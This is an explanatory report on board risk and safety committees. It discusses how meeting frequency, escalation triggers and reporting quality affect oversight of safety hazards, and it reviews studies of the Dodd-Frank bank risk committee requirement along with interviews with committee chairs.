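# Board risk committees and how often they meet: do they change how organisations manage safety risk?

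## What a board risk committee is and what it can do about safety

A board risk committee is a standing group of company directors who review risk on behalf of the full board. Banks have such committees, as do many companies whose work can kill people, such as mine operators, refiners, airlines, nuclear operators and, more recently, some developers of artificial intelligence. A hospital may call its committee a quality committee, while a chemical company may call it a safety committee or a health, safety and environment committee. In several industries, laws and codes prescribe how often the committee meets, on the assumption that directors who review safety regularly will make the organisation safer. Whether directors can do this depends on what information they receive and what power they have to act on it.

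### The board and its committees

A company's board of directors oversees its executives and answers to its owners. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, the board either manages the business itself or directs the people who do. Boards of large companies mostly direct others. They choose and dismiss the chief executive, approve strategy, budgets and major investments, set executive pay and monitor the results. Some countries have a single board of executives and outsiders, while others have two-tier systems, in which a supervisory board of non-executives oversees a management board of executives.

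According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, directors owe the company and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that publishes corporate governance principles, treats care as a duty to act on full information. It says good practice is for directors to satisfy themselves that the company's information and compliance systems are fundamentally sound. A director therefore doesn't need to know whether a particular valve works, but should have reason to believe the company would find out if it didn't.

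Boards delegate to committees because a dozen people who meet a few times a year cannot examine every subject in depth. A committee of three or four directors can spend an afternoon on one subject. It can also exclude executives from decisions in which they have a stake, such as how much they are paid or how their own accounts are checked. For that reason, stock exchanges set rules on who sits on boards and committees. The New York Stock Exchange requires most of its listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, meaning people who the board has formally judged to have no material relationship with the company.

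Nearly every listed company has an audit committee, which oversees the accounts, the outside auditors and the internal controls over financial reporting. On the New York Stock Exchange it must have at least three members, and American securities rules require it to run a channel through which employees can anonymously raise concerns about accounting and auditing. Employees need another way to report safety concerns, such as a corroded pipe.

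A risk committee looks at what could go wrong, in the accounts or anywhere else in the company. Many companies outside finance have no separate risk committee and give this work to the audit committee. The OECD sees a case for separating the two because companies now recognise many non-financial risks, which an overloaded audit committee has little time to review. But even a board with a separate risk committee may not review safety risk, which is the chance that the company's work injures or kills people or causes large-scale harm. The committee may spend its time on credit, currencies, lawsuits and data theft. Finding out whether it covers safety requires reading its mandate and preferably its agendas.

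A board committee is different from a management committee, which is a group of executives and specialists who run or review safety below board level. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the example of a steering committee that a large chemical company might set up to oversee new safety measurements. People on such a committee know the plant, and many can order a repair the same day. They also work for the chief executive, whose targets for output and cost may add to the safety risk. Directors on a board committee know far less about the plant, but the chief executive reports to the board, so they can challenge those targets.

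### What a committee works with

The charter is the committee's written mandate, in which the board sets out the committee's subject, membership, powers and usually a minimum number of meetings. The OECD wants boards to define and disclose all this so that investors can judge what a committee is for. The chair commonly sets the agenda for each meeting with help from executives, and a committee whose charter includes safety can still spend little time on it.

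Most of what the committee knows comes from the management report, the papers and briefings in which executives tell directors about hazards, incidents and the state of the controls. This is awkward because the committee relies largely on management to learn how well management is performing. The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, so they are under no legal pressure to re-investigate everything they read. The OECD recommends ways to reduce this dependence, including direct access to the internal auditor and the chief risk officer (the executive who runs the risk function), and independent advice at the company's expense.

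A committee can also hold an executive session, a part of the meeting with few or no managers present, so that directors can talk candidly. NACD's *Executive Sessions* (2024), a briefing from the American association of company directors, puts the minimum for full boards at one a year for companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange and two for those on Nasdaq. A safety committee could use such a session to hear from the head of safety without the chief executive in the room.

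The weakest power, which every committee has, is to ask questions. It still matters, because an executive who must answer a question in three months' time has a reason to find out the answer. The next is the power to advise. Usually the committee recommends and the full board decides, and the OECD says the board as a whole stays responsible for the decision unless the law provides otherwise. A committee with its own budget can also commission an audit from outside engineers, which gives it a source of facts that management does not control.

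The strongest power a committee could have is to delay or stop an activity, for example by keeping a unit shut until it is repaired or holding back a product. Delaware law lets a board give a committee, even one with a single director, nearly all of its authority over the business. The main exceptions are changes to the bylaws and matters on which shareholders must vote. The statute does not mention halting a plant, but a board that can halt one can presumably delegate the decision. It must do so expressly, in a resolution or the bylaws; otherwise the committee can only try to persuade those who hold the power.

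### Two kinds of safety, two kinds of measurement

Safety figures in a board paper can mislead an attentive reader because "safety" covers two different things. Personal safety concerns accidents to individuals at work, such as a fall from a ladder. Process safety concerns the rare, large accidents caused by what the plant does, such as a leak of flammable gas that ignites. Hopkins (2009) points out in *Thinking about process safety indicators* that most injuries and deaths at work come from personal safety hazards. Injury statistics therefore show how well a company manages those hazards, but indicate almost nothing about how well it manages process safety. Hopkins, a sociologist of industrial accidents, compares this with airlines, where nobody would judge the safety of flights by the number of working days that staff lose to injury.

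Indicators can also be lagging or leading. In the simplest usage, a lagging indicator measures harm that has already happened, such as the number of injuries last quarter that kept someone off work. A leading indicator measures the state of the safeguards before harm happens, such as the share of pressure valves overdue for inspection. In the Energy Institute's *Performance indicators* (2011), leading indicators give some measure of the controls before a problem occurs, and lagging indicators give evidence afterwards of how those controls performed.

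In practice, leading and lagging indicators are hard to tell apart. Most people would see a near miss, in which a safeguard fails and nobody is hurt, as an early warning, but HSE counts it as lagging because a control has already failed. Hopkins finds that even the official guidance uses the terms inconsistently, and he considers the distinction largely irrelevant to judging how well a site manages safety. He asks instead whether the events happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. A single refinery may go decades without an explosion, so a count of zero is very little evidence of how well it manages safety. Leaks are more common, so a rise in their number is informative. A very large company may also be able to calculate a meaningful death rate across all its sites when no single site could.

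For alarms that warn of dangerous pressure, for example, a company can count how many tests staff carried out on time, how many alarms failed when tested, and how many failed when needed. Staff may do every test on schedule and find that a fifth of the alarms do not work. A committee that receives only the percentage of tests done on time will see 100% and will not learn about the faulty alarms.

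Directors who see only failures also learn about problems late. HSE stresses that chance often determines whether a failed control leads to a small incident or a catastrophe, and controls deteriorate if nobody attends to them. After major accidents, the regulator has often met senior managers who sincerely believed the controls were working.

### From hazard to action

A committee meeting can make a plant safer only if someone notices a hazard, the hazard is included in a report, the committee understands it and asks a question or makes a decision, management acts, and the committee then checks that the action worked.

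A board risk committee has a role in a safety problem when it can't be resolved locally. For example, a relief valve, which lets pressure out of a vessel before the vessel bursts, might seize at one of a company's forty plants. A technician has to test the valve and recognise the fault. If the plant manager can replace the valve that week, the board doesn't need to know, and most such faults should be resolved this way. The committee becomes involved if the manager has no budget for new valves, if a repair would require a shutdown that head office does not want, or if the same fault keeps appearing at other plants.

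News of a safety problem has to travel upwards through people who may not welcome it. The OECD's *Corporate Governance for Process Safety* (2012) recommends that leaders of hazardous industries remove the barriers to reporting bad news, and suggests direct lines of communication from the shop floor to the top. Without such a line, a seized valve at one plant may reach the directors only as a fraction of a percentage point in an average over forty plants, if it reaches them at all.

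If the information does reach the committee, somebody on it must understand that a late inspection of relief valves is a different matter from a late inspection of fire doors. Under the same OECD guidance, executives should explain what each indicator is for when they present it, and leaders should know which questions to ask. A useful question would be how many relief valves failed their last test, and at which plants. A useful decision would be to pay for replacements, or to refuse a budget cut that would postpone them. Management must then buy the valves, shut down the units and fit them. At a later meeting, the committee must find out whether this happened. Open actions from audits and investigations are easy to lose track of, and the guidance makes senior leaders accountable for completing them.

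A failure at any of the five steps from noticing a fault to management's action can leave the fault unaddressed. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, to use an invented figure, and did so independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed about 59% of the time. Making one step perfect would raise that to about 66%, which would be a worthwhile improvement but would still leave about a third of faults unaddressed.

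Meeting frequency affects only some of the links. If a fault surfaces the day after a quarterly meeting, the committee will not meet again for three months, and monthly meetings shorten that delay. More meetings also give the committee more chances to ask questions and check whether earlier promises were kept. They do not make a technician test the valve or a plant manager pass on the result. They also do not teach a lawyer or banker to read an inspection report, although practice may help a little.

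A company can also shorten the wait without scheduling more meetings, by adopting an escalation trigger, a rule that sends specified kinds of event to the committee at once. The Delaware Code lets a committee meet by telephone, or act without a meeting if all its members consent in writing or electronically. A committee with four scheduled meetings a year and a good trigger may hear of a dangerous fault sooner than one that meets every month but relies on the papers for each meeting.

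Whether board risk committees improve safety involves several questions: whether having a committee makes a difference, whether a committee that meets more often does better, and whether the result depends on what directors hear and do in meetings. These questions need separate answers because a company may have a committee that seldom meets, or one that meets often but discusses injury rates and overlooks seized relief valves.

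There is also much more evidence on some of these questions than on others, because companies make only some of the relevant information public. Researchers can learn from public filings whether a company has a committee, and when a law forces companies to create one, they can compare the years before and after. They can also count meetings where companies disclose the number. But the details of what committees discuss are in minutes and briefing papers that companies keep private, and outsiders usually get to read those only after an accident has led to an inquiry or a lawsuit. The best-known discussions therefore come mostly from companies where something had already gone badly wrong.

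## Why more frequent meetings might help, and why they might not

The case for meeting more often rests largely on reasoning about what extra meetings would change. The most obvious change is a shorter wait between the discovery of a hazard and the next meeting. If a hazard can come to light on any day of the year, the average wait is about 45 days with quarterly meetings and about 15 with monthly ones. Extra meetings also add agenda time. A committee that spends three hours on safety each quarter has 12 hours a year, or 18 minutes per plant in a company with forty plants. Monthly meetings of the same length would raise that to 54 minutes.

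Directors can also follow up sooner. If they ask in March how many relief valves failed their last test, a committee that meets monthly can get the answer in April, while one that meets quarterly waits until June. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, in *What do Boards Really Do?*, read the minutes of board and committee meetings and found that directors asked for further information or an update on 8% of the issues they discussed, and took an initiative of their own on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, though, directors went beyond approval by doing at least one of these things or declining to vote with the chief executive. The minutes can't show whether extra meetings would have produced extra requests or only spread the same ones over more dates.

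Executives may also behave differently because a meeting is coming. A plant manager who expects questions about overdue valve tests may get them done beforehand. But effort aimed at a date tends to fall away afterwards. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator who pays to inspect a firm whose quality depends partly on effort the regulator can't see. A firm that knows the dates has much more reason to try hard just before an inspection than just after. Random inspections therefore sustain effort at the lowest cost, and restaurant hygiene checks usually work this way. Fixed dates do better when the inspector mainly wants information and the firm would look after quality anyway, as in the paper's example of scheduled aircraft checks.

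More frequent committee meetings shorten the slack period without removing it. How much this matters depends on what people do in the rush before each meeting. Testing forty overdue valves is useful whenever it happens, but relabelling them as "rescheduled" only makes the chart look better. A committee meeting is also a much weaker check than the inspection in the model, which fully reveals the firm's quality on the day, because directors mostly see what executives have written. An unannounced audit of a few plants would probably do more to keep managers alert than an extra meeting.

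### A simple model of the timing

The benefit of a shorter wait between meetings depends on how much time passes between a hazard's first warning signs and the harm it causes. The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate this and is not an estimate for any company.

Suppose a fault shows signs for W days before it causes an accident. Executives need L days to prepare papers, so a meeting can help only if it falls in the last W − L days of the warning. If meetings take place every T days and the warning starts on a random day, the chance of this is (W − L)/T, or 1 if the usable period is longer than the interval between meetings. The report must then carry the warning, which has chance q, and the committee must act in time, which has chance a. Together:

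Chance of useful intervention = min(1, (W − L)/T) × q × a

The table gives the results when W is 90 days, L is 10 days and a is 0.5. It covers poor reporting, where one report in five carries the warning, and good reporting, where four in five do.

| Days between meetings | Chance that a meeting falls in time | Useful intervention, q = 0.2 | Useful intervention, q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 | 44% | 4% | 18% |
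| 91 | 88% | 9% | 35% |
| 30 | 100% | 10% | 40% |

Going from two meetings a year to four doubles the chance of a useful intervention. When reporting is poor (q = 0.2), going from four to twelve adds only about one percentage point, because a quarterly committee already meets in time in 88% of cases. At that value of q, the formula can't give more than 10%, even if the committee meets every day. Better reports raise the quarterly figure from 9% to 35%.

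The benefit of meeting more often depends on how much warning the committee gets. With 20 days' warning, 10 of them spent preparing papers, a quarterly meeting falls in time in 11% of cases and a monthly one in 33%. Meeting monthly therefore triples the chance of a useful intervention, but when reporting is poor, that chance rises only from about 1% to 3%. With less than 10 days' warning, a committee that waits for papers cannot act in time, however often it meets. A pipe that corrodes over three years gives enough warning for a committee that meets only twice a year to meet in time.

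The formula's most important assumption is that the two or three monthly meetings that fit into the 80 usable days count as a single opportunity. This is right if every report leaves out the same thing, perhaps because the template has no line for failed valves or the plant manager has decided that the problem isn't worth mentioning. But it is too pessimistic if each report offers a new chance to spot the fault. An overworked analyst might miss it in April and catch it in May, and the signs often get clearer as an accident approaches. If every meeting offered a separate 10% chance, the overall chance would be about 24% with monthly meetings and still 9% with quarterly ones.

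In an intermediate case, a warning omitted once stays omitted, but directors who do receive it get several chances to act on it. With monthly meetings, the overall chance that directors act on the warning is then about 17%. It cannot exceed 20%, because in the other 80% of cases the warning never reaches them.

The model also assumes that q and a stay the same however often the committee meets. Directors who see the figures every month might get better at reading them, which would raise a. But if more meetings made reports thinner or less candid, q would fall. If q is 0.2 with quarterly meetings, monthly meetings do worse than quarterly ones once q drops below about 0.18. Finally, the model leaves out problems that managers fix before a meeting to avoid explaining them, so it understates the value of meetings that people take seriously.

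### What executives tell a stricter board

There is a theoretical reason to think q might fall. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) note that a board both advises and monitors the chief executive. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but he also helps the directors monitor him more closely. An independent board monitors him harder, so he has more reason to withhold information from it. They conclude that a board friendly to management can sometimes be the best choice.

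Their argument is about independence, and it applies to meeting frequency only if the chief executive experiences extra meetings as tougher monitoring. This is plausible if directors spend each meeting asking why managers didn't keep last month's promises, but less so if they spend it finding money for safety equipment such as new valves.

Safety differs from most disputes between boards and executives because no chief executive wants an explosion. But a chief executive may want to postpone an expensive shutdown, which is easier to do if the directors don't know how many valves have failed.

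A better reply is that directors can find things out for themselves. In the model described in *Biased Boards* (2024), a board learns by talking to the chief executive and by gathering information, for example by reading through binders of detailed business data before a meeting. The chief executive's silence matters less when directors have another source. But management would normally supply the binders too, so a safety committee would do better to visit plants, talk privately to the head of safety and hire its own engineers. All of this takes time, but not necessarily more formal meetings.

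In the minutes that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read, boards disagreed with the chief executive only 3.3% of the time, and on 99% of issues the directors saw only one option. Executives may have met so little resistance because they brought only proposals they expected to pass, so the low rate of disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that they had little to fear from being open with the board. A safety committee that wants to hear about an option management rejected, such as shutting the unit now, will usually have to ask for it. The US Federal Reserve's *SR 21-3 / CA 21-1*, its 2021 guidance for boards of the large financial companies it supervises, describes an effective board as one that directs senior managers on what information it needs.

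### What extra meetings cost the rest of the board

Informing a committee better can also leave the rest of the board less informed. Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2021), in *Death by committee?*, studied American boards from 1996 to 2010 and found that the share of director meetings held in committees made up only of outside directors rose from 25% to 45%. In a 2016 draft, Adams and colleagues reported that committee meetings nearly doubled, from about 11 to about 20 a year per company, around the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after several accounting scandals. The number of committees hardly changed. Companies mostly gave existing committees more work and more meetings, so the findings are relevant to frequency as well as structure.

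Adams and colleagues' explanation depends on the difference between the formal right to decide and actual control over the decision. An executive who sits on a committee shares the right to decide, so he has a reason to tell the other members what he knows. An executive who attends as a guest can influence the decision only through what he tells the members, so he has a reason to be selective.

They tested this partly by looking at directors' purchases of shares in their own companies. When committees made up only of outside directors accounted for more of a board's meetings, the stock market responded less favourably to news that outside directors had bought shares, and those purchases performed worse over the following months, which suggests that the outsiders knew less. In the draft, inside directors' purchases did better under the same conditions, which fits the idea that executives were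 keeping more to themselves.

Company decisions seemed to suffer as well. An increase of one standard deviation in the meetings measure was associated with a 0.72% lower market reaction when the company announced an acquisition. An increase as large as the one around Sarbanes-Oxley was associated with a 2.49% fall in Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. The fall was only 0.45% when the measure was based on committees' stated responsibilities instead of their meetings.

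None of these outcomes measures safety, and the draft excludes banks and utilities. Companies in difficulty may also give their committees more work, although the draft uses statistical methods intended to deal with this. Adams and colleagues are cautious about policy and suggest that regulators may have to accept somewhat lower company values in return for fewer corporate failures. Many people would accept that trade-off to prevent refinery explosions, but the study doesn't show whether more committee work would prevent any.

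Directors who aren't on the committee may also stop thinking about safety because they assume someone else is dealing with it. Overlapping committee membership is a partial remedy. Gai, Cheng and Wu (2021), in *Board design and governance failures at peer firms*, studied how boards responded when similar companies had to correct their published accounts. They argue that boards usually responded symbolically, by appointing relatively inexperienced directors, but that boards with members on both the audit and nomination committees were more likely to respond substantively. Similarly, a member of the safety committee who also sits on the pay committee could raise the repair backlog when that committee discusses executives' bonuses.

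Directors' time is limited too. Using Australian data, Gray and Nowland's (2018) *Director workloads, attendance and firm performance* found that attendance fell as directors had more meetings to attend, and that this significantly reduced the benefit of the extra meetings. It did not necessarily remove the benefit, but a committee of four that meets monthly gets less from each meeting when one member is missing.

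Routine business can take up more of a committee's time when it meets more often. Suppose a committee spreads its 12 hours a year over twelve one-hour meetings, and that approving minutes and going through the standard charts takes 40 minutes each time. That leaves four hours a year for anything new, compared with more than nine if it held four three-hour meetings. A company can avoid this by adding hours along with meetings, or by circulating the routine papers and discussing only the exceptions.

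The evidence that routine crowds out other business comes mainly from banks. Before the Federal Reserve issued its *Proposed Guidance on Supervisory Expectation for Boards of Directors* (2017), a review lasting several years found that boards often spent significant time on regulatory demands outside their core work, and that the quantity and complexity of information could overwhelm them. Some of those demands came from the Federal Reserve itself, and the first phase of the review identified 27 of its own letters containing more than 170 expectations of boards. According to Banking Exchange's *Fed’s Powell defends board proposal*, Jerome Powell, then a Federal Reserve governor, said that directors felt buried in "hundreds or even thousands of pages of highly granular information". These complaints are about regulators' demands and the volume of paper, but a company that produces a full set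 of papers for every meeting will also give directors more to read each time it adds one.

Directors who see plant-level figures every month may also begin to manage the plants. If the committee decides which valves to replace first, managers may start waiting for its instructions, and at the next meeting the directors will be reviewing their own decision. The Federal Reserve found that its expectations of boards had become hard to distinguish from its expectations of senior managers, and proposed to drop those that involved boards in day-to-day operations. A committee that meets monthly can avoid managing the plants if it asks whether managers have prioritised repairs sensibly and leaves the priorities to them. This is harder when the committee has the power to keep a unit shut, because using that power is an operating decision.

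### A fixed calendar or an escalation trigger

An escalation trigger deals with delay more directly, because a specified event goes to the committee at once. In the model, the interval T drops out and L shrinks to the time it takes to make a call. The result is then the chance that somebody uses the trigger multiplied by the chance that the committee acts. If people use the trigger for half of all dangerous faults and the committee still acts half the time, the result is 25%, compared with 9% for quarterly meetings with poor reports. But if the managers who would have left a fault out of the report also decide whether it meets the trigger, they may escalate only one fault in five, which gives 10%, the same as monthly meetings.

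Triggers work badly for problems that build up slowly. A maintenance backlog that grows by 1% a month may never produce an event worth calling a director about, but a committee that looks at the trend each quarter could notice it. The threshold is also hard to set. If it is too low, directors get so many calls that they stop paying attention, and if it is too high, the call comes after the accident. If no call comes, it may be because nothing has happened or because nobody has reported it, and directors can at least ask which at a scheduled meeting.

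More frequent meetings might help when a hazard develops faster than the committee meets, or when agendas are so full that new problems have to wait for the next meeting. They do little good when the committee's papers leave out the same information every time.

Much depends on who decides when a problem goes to the board. Under the Federal Reserve's 2017 proposal, examiners would send most of their findings to senior managers, and would ask the board to act only if managers failed to fix the problem or if it concerned the board's own responsibilities. This keeps minor matters away from directors, and the people who decide when to escalate don't work for the bank. But the board may not have to act on a serious finding until managers have failed to fix it. A company without outside examiners can get some of the same independence by requiring escalation when its records show a specific failure,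 such as a relief valve that fails two tests in a row or a repair that is 60 days overdue, instead of leaving the decision to someone's judgement.

Regular schedules and event triggers can also support each other. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, modelled someone who wants an agent to comply with a rule and to report when it doesn't. In their model, that person does best by inspecting at regular intervals and suspending inspections while the agent is reporting a failure. People have more reason to report a fault now if a scheduled check is likely to expose it later. Varas and colleagues favoured random inspections for sustaining effort, but the regulator in their model learns about quality by inspecting and doesn't rely on self-reports.

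Committee meetings give managers a reason to report safety problems only if the directors can find out what the managers left out, and they can't do that using papers the managers wrote. At each quarterly meeting, the directors could ask for a list of every event that met the threshold for reporting, and have the internal auditors compare it with the plants' test records.

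## Banks that were required to have a risk committee

Comparing companies that have a risk committee with companies that don't can easily mislead, because a company that chooses to set one up may already be unusually careful or unusually worried about something. A natural experiment avoids this problem because an outside event, such as a new law, forces the change. The best one for board risk committees comes from American banking, where a 2010 law required large banks to create them. Two teams of researchers have studied the law's effects, and neither found that the banks forced to create a committee became less risky.

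### What the law requires

The Dodd-Frank Act became law in July 2010, in response to the financial crisis of 2007–2008. It required publicly traded bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of the board. The Federal Reserve did not finish the detailed rule until March 2014, and companies with less than $50 billion in assets had until July 2015 to comply. In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion.

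The Federal Reserve's *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023) requires the committee to meet at least quarterly and to review reports from the chief risk officer at least as often. The committee must have a written charter, full records of its proceedings, an independent chair and at least one member who has managed risk at a large, complex financial firm. The chief risk officer reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive, so directors can hear about problems from someone other than the chief executive.

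Before the 2018 change, banks with between $10 billion and $50 billion in assets were subject to a lighter version of the rule. The text in LegalFix's *Risk committee requirement for publicly traded bank holding companies* has the same minimum of quarterly meetings, but does not mention a chief risk officer or specify how often management must report to the committee.

Some banks did more than the minimum before the rule was final. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) describes a risk committee at KeyCorp, a regional bank in Cleveland, that met six times a year. At Fifth Third, a bank in Cincinnati, the chief risk officer sent its risk committee a monthly summary of the main risk figures.

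### Did the forced banks become less risky?

*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) tested the committee requirement together with the requirement that banks with at least $50 billion in assets appoint a chief risk officer. One of its methods, difference-in-differences, took the change in risk at banks that the law forced to create a committee and subtracted the change over the same period at similar banks that already had one. Looking only at the forced banks before and after the law would be misleading, because bank risk rises and falls for many reasons unrelated to committees. For example, if share prices became 10% less volatile at the forced banks and 8% less volatile at the others, the estimated effect of the new committees would be a reduction of two percentage points.

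*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, covers 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Of these, 52 had more than $10 billion in assets both when the Act passed and in 2014, when the Federal Reserve checked their size. Only 14 of the 52 did not yet comply with the committee requirement when the Act passed, and the other 38 already had a committee. The researchers left out the years between the Act's passage and each bank's compliance, so a bank that created its committee in 2012 contributed data up to 2010 and from 2013 onwards.

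Comparing these 14 banks with the other 38 helps because all of them were large enough for the committee rule to apply. The Act also introduced other changes, such as stress tests and restrictions on trading, but their effects cancel out in the comparison if they were the same for both groups.

The researchers mainly measured risk by the volatility of a bank's daily share returns. They also looked at tail risk, which is the average loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, and at estimates of how likely the bank was to default within a year. Volatility fell a lot after the law at both groups of banks. It fell more at the banks that already had committees, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Some of the fall may reflect the end of the crisis, but in the committee analysis volatility was still lower after the law when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009.

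Their other method, regression discontinuity, relies on a bank with $11 billion in assets being much like one with $9 billion, except that the law required only the larger one to have a committee. If committees reduce risk, risk should drop suddenly at the $10 billion threshold. The researchers compared banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets and found no clear drop. They could not do the same for chief risk officers because only three usable banks were close enough to the $50 billion threshold.

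The published study extends the data to 2018. According to the researchers' summary, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), they ran 120 versions of the analysis using five measures of risk. The new committee or chief risk officer was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of versions, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant effect in the remaining 83%. If the requirements had no effect, the usual 5% test would still produce false reductions in 2% or 3% of cases, which is close to the 3% they found.

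The increases are more frequent than would be expected by chance, but the 120 versions reuse the same banks, so they are not independent tests. In the 2019 version, the increase came from chief risk officers, not committees. Appointing a chief risk officer was associated with a rise in volatility of about 23% of the typical level. But only four banks above $50 billion lacked one when the Act passed, so events at one or two of them could explain much of this rise.

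Only 14 banks in the study were forced to form a committee, so a modest benefit could also have gone unnoticed. Risk rose more during the crisis at the banks that already had committees, so it had further to fall afterwards, which could hide a small improvement at the forced banks. Leaving out the crisis years partly addresses this problem, and the researchers still found no effect of committees on volatility. Given these results, committees are unlikely to have produced the large, general reduction in risk that Congress seems to have had in mind.

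An average effect of zero could have several explanations. Banks may have created committees without giving them any power, or filled them with directors who couldn't recognise a serious problem. The committees may also have changed decisions, leading some banks to take less risk and others to take more. LeBow College of Business' *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), a summary from the university of one of the researchers, suggests another explanation: the banks that stood to benefit from a committee may have had one before the law required it.

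### Which banks benefit from a committee

This last explanation is central to *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, *Journal of Financial and Quantitative Analysis*, 2026), which compares the risk committee to the audit committee. Directors cannot check the accounts themselves, so the few on the audit committee make sure that the process behind the accounts is sound, and the rest can then rely on the figures. A risk committee can do the same for measurements of risk.

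Whether a bank needs a risk committee depends on its business. A bank that lends to households and local firms can follow its risks through loan losses and similar figures, which the audit committee already oversees. A bank that trades derivatives needs other measures, such as value at risk, an estimate of the most it could lose at a given level of confidence. Unlike loan losses, these measures are forward-looking, and there are no standard rules for calculating them. Someone has to check that every division calculates them in the same way and stays within its limits, and the full board of a large bank does not have time to do this.

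A committee also has drawbacks, such as the danger that the other directors stop paying attention to risk. Stulz and colleagues therefore expect it to be worthwhile mainly at large, complex banks and at banks with little capital to absorb a loss. Data from 2006, well before the Act, mostly fit this. Banks were more likely to have a risk committee if they were larger, more complex or had less capital. There was also some evidence, in only one version of the analysis, that boards with many directors appointed under the current chief executive were less likely to have one. This would fit the idea that some executives prefer less oversight.

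If most boards had chosen sensibly whether to have a risk committee, forcing the remaining banks to create one would change little. A useful committee also might not reduce risk, because directors who trust the bank's measurements of risk may let it take more. A good committee should instead reduce excessive risk, meaning risk that doesn't earn the bank enough to justify it. Stulz and colleagues measured this with the Sharpe ratio, which divides a share's return above the risk-free interest rate by its volatility.

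### The crisis, and the years around the law

Stulz and colleagues first looked at whether risk committees had helped banks during the crisis. In 2006, 24 of the 61 banks in their sample with more than $10 billion in assets had one. They used the banks' characteristics in 2006 to explain their results in 2007 and 2008. Some data were missing, which left 77 observations, each covering one bank in one year. Banks with committees did not have less volatile share prices, fewer bad loans or better Sharpe ratios, and their return on assets was lower. The share of committee members with risk expertise made no significant difference to any outcome.

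This is weaker evidence than a natural experiment, because the banks chose whether to have a committee. Banks that expected trouble may have been more likely to set one up, which would make committees look less useful than they were. With about 39 banks a year, the analysis could also miss a real difference. Still, if committees had strongly protected banks in the crisis, some sign of it would probably have appeared.

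The researchers then followed large banks from 2003 to 2018, comparing each bank's results before and after it introduced a committee. They treated committees created before 2010 as voluntary and those created in 2010 or later as forced. They also measured risk expertise as the share of members who had served on risk committees elsewhere, had been a finance chief or treasurer at another company, or had an MBA or a master's degree in finance. They did not count members who also sat on the audit committee. The table lists the statistically significant associations.

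| When the bank created its committee | After the committee started | Where more members had risk expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 (voluntary) | Lower tail risk, but higher share-price volatility, lower return on equity and lower share returns | Fewer non-performing loans and a higher Sharpe ratio |
| 2010 or later (forced) | None | More loan losses, and higher returns on assets and equity |

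Among banks that were required to have a risk committee, having one brought no detectable reduction in risk, which agrees with the results of Balasubramanyan and colleagues. The results for banks that set one up voluntarily are harder to interpret, because their share prices fell less on the worst days but swung more from day to day, and their shareholders earned less. The journal's abstract describes these banks as having lower risk, but that is true of only one of the two share-price measures.

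The most encouraging result concerns expertise. When half of a voluntary committee's members had risk expertise, rather than none, the bank's non-performing loans (loans on which borrowers have fallen behind) were lower by 0.25% of its assets. That is a large difference compared with the 2006 average of 0.5% for banks with committees. But a bank that recruits experts to its board may also be tightening its lending in other ways, and the method accounts only for differences between banks that stay constant over time. An MBA is also only a rough indication that a director understands credit risk.

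The findings on voluntary committees also changed between versions of the paper. In a draft with the same title, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2022) found no fall in risk after banks created a committee, whether voluntarily or because the law required it. The draft used a larger sample, with 95 large banks in 2006 instead of 61, and counted committees created during 2010 as voluntary. It did not yet include the analysis of members' expertise. A result that depends on such choices needs confirmation from other data, but both versions report no fall in risk at banks that were required to have a committee.

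### What committee chairs say they do

Share prices can't show what happens in a committee, so in 2017 one of the researchers interviewed 19 risk committee chairs at American financial firms, 14 of which were banks. The interviews lasted 132 minutes on average, and the researchers promised the chairs and their firms anonymity.

The chairs estimated that regulatory matters took up an average of 53.7% of meeting time. Much of that time was spent dealing with the last inspection or preparing for the next one, and at some banks on stress tests. Chairs disagreed about whether it was time well spent. One chair quoted in the draft by Stulz and colleagues said regulators made the committee concentrate on areas that seemed less risky than others it would have preferred to discuss. The chair of a larger bank's committee said very little of the work was box-ticking, but that members took extra care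 over records because regulators check them for evidence that directors challenged management.

The chairs had a lot of contact with management outside formal meetings. All 18 who answered the question said they dealt mainly with the chief risk officer, usually both in person and by phone. The researchers also had two AI language models classify the transcripts of the 14 bank interviews. In every transcript that gave a clear answer, the chair or other members talked to the chief risk officer outside meetings without the chief executive. One chair also questioned people a level below to check whether their answers matched what the head of the department had said.

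Committees had enough time for new problems in 38% of the transcripts with a clear answer according to one model, and in 75% according to the other. The interviews therefore don't show clearly how much other work the regulatory work displaced.

The chairs reported that disagreement with management over risk policy was rare, rating its frequency at 1.7 on average on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. Some explained that executives and committee chairs had talked before the meeting and settled on proposals everyone could accept. One said "we don't have to have any debates over which direction we're headed." Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach also found little open disagreement in board minutes. Both findings are hard to interpret, because directors may have changed a proposal in a phone call beforehand or may not have questioned it at all.

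The chairs thought highly of their committees' work. In the draft, they rated their confidence that they received the right information at 4.4 out of 5. None of the chairs whose committees were required by law said they would return the work to the audit committee if they could. But the researchers had identified 203 firms with suitable committees, and the chairs who agreed to a two-hour interview probably took the job more seriously than most. Few chairs would describe their own committee as a rubber stamp, even anonymously. The researchers call their sample a convenience sample but say they have no reason to think it biased the results. They also disclose that one of them chairs a bank's board and two others have done consulting work in the industry.

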